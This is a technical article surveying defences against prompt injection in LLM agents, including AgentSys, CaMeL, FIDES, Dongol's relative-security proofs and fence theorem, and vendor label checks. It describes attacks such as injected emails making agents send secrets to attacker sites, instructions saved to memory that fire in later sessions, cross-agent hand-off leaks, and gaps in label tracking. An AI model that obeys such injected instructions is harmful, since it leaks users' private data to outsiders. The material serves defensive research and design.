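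In AgentSys, before the main agent calls a tool, it specifies the information it needs, such as a colleague's name and email address. A temporary worker agent reads the raw result and returns only those fields, and the application discards the worker's context. If the worker tries to use a tool that could change something, a validator model that never receives the outside text compares the call with the user's request. If the validator rejects the call, another model strips the tool result of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again.

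The team tested several designs on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini:

| Design | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate | Tokens used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% | 0.82 million |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 6.09 million |
| AgentSys, isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% | – |
| AgentSys, complete | 64.4% | 0.8% | 3.25 million |

Isolation provided most of the protection. Without it, the validator and the cleaning step together let through 8.6% of attacks. AgentSys also preserved far more of the agent's usefulness than CaMeL did, but it used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

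Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets some outside text reach the model that plans. A field for a name can contain a whole sentence, and the main agent's code checks only that the worker returned valid JSON, not that it returned only the requested fields. An automated attacker that adapted to the defence raised the attack success rate to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in banking.

### A definition of security for useful agents

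A benchmark can show that certain attacks fail, but only a proof can rule out all attacks of a given kind, and a proof needs a definition of security. Under the traditional definition, noninterference, nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's secrets. An assistant that sends its user's free times to anyone who requests a meeting violates noninterference, even if the user wants it to send them.

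*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proposes a less demanding standard, relative security, with a formal framework named PlanTERS. The standard compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same fixed plan and the same monitor, the code that allows or denies each tool call. The only difference is that the reference agent's model never obeys outside text. The real agent is relatively secure if injections can make it reveal only what the reference agent could also be made to reveal.

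Formally, take two runs, *r*₁ and *r*₂, in which the user has different secrets, σ₁ and σ₂. Let Act be what the attacker sends and Obs what the attacker observes. The runs leak if

Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

because the attacker sent the same text in both and can tell the secrets apart from what came back. For every leak of the real agent, relative security requires a leak of the reference agent between the same two secrets.

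The reference agent may receive a different email from the one the real agent receives. Suppose an injection makes the meeting assistant send its user's calendar. The assistant passes, because a genuine meeting request would have made the reference agent send the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code.

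This flexibility allows an injection that reveals an entire secret number to count as relatively secure, even when the reference agent accepts only one guess at the number and replies only "right" or "wrong", because a suitable guess can tell any two numbers apart. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter, uniform version, in which the reference agent's input can depend on what the attacker sent but not on the secret.

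### Early, middle and late locks

Dongol's simplest example is a leaky summariser. Its plan is to look up the user's account number, read an email and show the user a summary. The agent also has a tool for opening web pages, which the plan never uses. An injection in the email makes the model open a page on the attacker's site with the account number in the address. The reference agent never opens a page, so the leaky summariser is not relatively secure.

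In the fenced summariser, the monitor disables the web tool when the agent reads the email. The model can still follow the injected instructions and try to call the tool, but the monitor blocks the call.

A plan can also withdraw a power itself, by including a step that locks the sending tool for the rest of the run. The position of that step determines what an injection can send:

| Lock | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
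|---|---|---|
| Late | Read email, read secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read email, lock, read secret | Data kept from an earlier session |
| Early | Lock, read email | Nothing |

The middle version can leak data even though the agent reads the secret only after the lock. An agent may start a session with data from an earlier one already in memory, and an injection can make the agent send that data between the email and the lock.

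### The fence theorem

Dongol's fence theorem generalises the fenced summariser. If, at the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection can call and never restores any of them, every plan is relatively secure.

The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call. The model may obey at any point after reading the injection, but the schedule is fixed in advance, so it cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's response. The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or any refused calls. The comparison covers only pairs of runs in which the same number of messages reaches the attacker between reads. The basic theorem applies to runs that end. For agents that run indefinitely, there is a further assumption that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

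The proof matches each run of the real agent to a run of the reference agent. When the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and nothing visible happens. The reference agent waits, and both then take the next step of the plan. The two runs therefore have the same secrets, incoming text and outgoing messages. This also satisfies the stricter, uniform definition. The proof does not require the model or the monitor to recognise an injection.

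Dongol produced the proofs with Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them. The proofs total about 31,600 lines and include verdicts on 25 small example agents.

The theorem does not measure usefulness, so a monitor that refuses every call would be perfectly secure. An office assistant that loses its sending tool when it opens an email can summarise the email but not reply to it.

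User approval can keep the tool available, but it has to cover the exact message. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can use that approval to send private data first, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the injection can at most send that reply early, though an attacker who can measure timing may still learn whether the private data matched the reply. This supports the earlier case for confirmation windows that approve only one exact call.

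### Several protected agents together

Agents can inherit trust from one another even when each is protected separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents on GPT-5.2, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained an injected instruction. The orchestrator's program obtained a summary of the records and included it in its request to a notification agent.

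The orchestrator treated the summary as untrusted data, but that status did not reach the notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the injected text and planned an extra step, which emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The attack succeeded even though each agent followed its own plan.

Multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. On an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. CaMeL on each agent stopped almost every attack in the benchmark, but an attacker can still exploit the hand-off between agents, as in the Slack example. The tests ran with CaMeL's data policies off. A policy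 on private data might have blocked the email if the notification agent could identify the data as private.

### Corrupted values in a sound plan

A plan can match the user's request and still use a value that an outsider has changed. If the user asks the office assistant to send a contract to the client's address on file, and an outsider has replaced that address, CaMeL's program will contain the right steps but send the contract to the wrong person. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop this, but only if the address is still labeled untrusted.

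The fence has a similar weakness when an injection can do more than make one call. In Dongol's example, the plan sends an email back to its sender, so the monitor leaves the sending tool available. The injection replaces the stored email with a secret, without making any call of its own, and the plan then sends the secret. Running injected code in a sandbox that discards its changes prevents this.

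Splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent an injection from leaking private data. If the plan has the quarantined model draft a reply from the user's private notes and a stranger's email, an injection in the email can make the model quote the notes. Labels stop the leak by marking any reply based on the notes as private, but in Dongol's example they also block the legitimate reply.

Information can leak through the agent's choices as well as its messages. Suppose a plan sends either 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so both pass the label check, but an injected answer can make the choice depend on the private notes. FIDES allows such leaks because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking them would rule out too many useful actions. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the conditions that affect them.

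Tracking conditions completely is difficult. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a gap in how CaMeL does it. In a simplified version of their example, a program starts with a flag that means "rich" and clears it if a customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, and the program can reveal it. They also found that CaMeL doesn't track its retry loop. Whether a policy blocked a run can therefore reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it. These gaps are probably harder to exploit than to demonstrate, because an outsider normally can't write CaMeL's program.

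### Text that returns from storage

The fence theorem holds only if the monitor never restores a withdrawn tool, but an assistant that works all day eventually needs its tools back. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent regains its sending tool with each new report from the user, while the previous email is still in the conversation. The injection in that email stays inactive until the tool is back, then causes the agent to use it. Google's early protection for Gemini's memory tool apparently had much the same flaw.

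Restoring the tools only in a new conversation solves this problem if nothing carries over from the old one. Dongol tests this condition with a model of Rehberger's 2024 attack on ChatGPT's memory. A hostile page makes the agent save an instruction to memory. The next session starts with an empty conversation and restores the tool for loading images, then loads the saved memory. The monitor withdraws the image tool when the agent reads a web page, but not when the agent loads a saved memory. The agent therefore still has the tool when it reads the saved instruction, and uses it to send the user's new message to the attacker.

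Dongol proves that the leak closes if the monitor treats loading memory as an untrusted read. But an assistant that loads its memory at the start of every session would then lose the fenced tools before the user had typed anything.

Labelling each memory separately would restrict the agent less, since only notes based on outside text would reduce its powers. But the label would have to survive every summary and rewrite, or a stranger's claim could pass later checks as the user's own preference. In FIDES's formal model, a tool passes labels on to whatever it writes. The AgentDojo tests assigned labels as tools read the data and did not involve long-term memory, so FIDES's perfect score there is not evidence that labels would survive months of storage.

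### What the proofs exclude

Relative security covers only information leaks. An agent could follow an injected instruction to delete files or pay a scammer and still be relatively secure, because those actions may reveal nothing. A fence would block them if it covered the right tools, but the theorem does not cover such actions. The strict policy in FIDES is broader because it restricts any consequential action that depends on untrusted data.

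Dongol also excludes multi-agent systems, mistakes by the planner, and tools whose answers depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. The framework doesn't cover agents that choose each tool call as they go, as many commercial agents do, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

The general claims do not cover poisoned tools, though Dongol models one case in which a malicious server hides instructions in a tool's description. Because the agent reads the descriptions first, the fence has to close at the start of the session and leave available only the tool that the user's task needs. Withdrawing only the malicious server's tools is not enough, because the injection can misuse a trusted tool.

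The theorem also assumes that every tool call and every outside text passes through the monitor. A chat window that loads an image automatically, as in EchoLeak, would break that assumption.

### Usefulness against protection

Some of the lost usefulness should return as models improve. Costa and colleagues traced many of FIDES's failures to GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the strongest models lost the least usefulness under multi-CaMeL.

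The rest of the loss is deliberate, because these designs are meant to stop agents from following instructions in files, and many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to do that. In 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the team-chat tasks, the right actions depend on data that the planner has to see, compared with 5% of the office tasks. A stronger model can't remove this conflict. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of banking tasks it completed.

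Better label tracking may recover some of the loss. Garby and colleagues built an agent that, with its checks always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

These designs work best when the request specifies the actions in advance, such as summarising mail or sending a known file to a known person. They work much less well for a request like "deal with my mail", because strangers' messages then help decide what the assistant does. A developer could apply strict rules by default and have the assistant ask the user when a check fails, though users would then see more confirmation requests.

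### What vendors have deployed

In 2025, Google mainly added user confirmations for risky actions in Gemini, along with better filters. Microsoft has since begun building label checks into its products. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Developers can use it to hide untrusted text in variables, query a quarantined model, and either block a tool call that breaks a policy or ask the user to approve it.

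GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has experimental label checks, which users must turn on. It keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it after each tool result. Microsoft says that the checks don't yet cover all tools, and that they support only GitHub's own tool server.

GitHub's server can label content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. An agent that has read both kinds of content then cannot post publicly. This rule would have stopped an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025, in which an issue filed on a public repository made an agent publish data from a private one.

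The labels are approximate, because an employee can paste a stranger's text into a private repository. The server would then label that text as trusted, and a policy that restricts only untrusted text would let it through.
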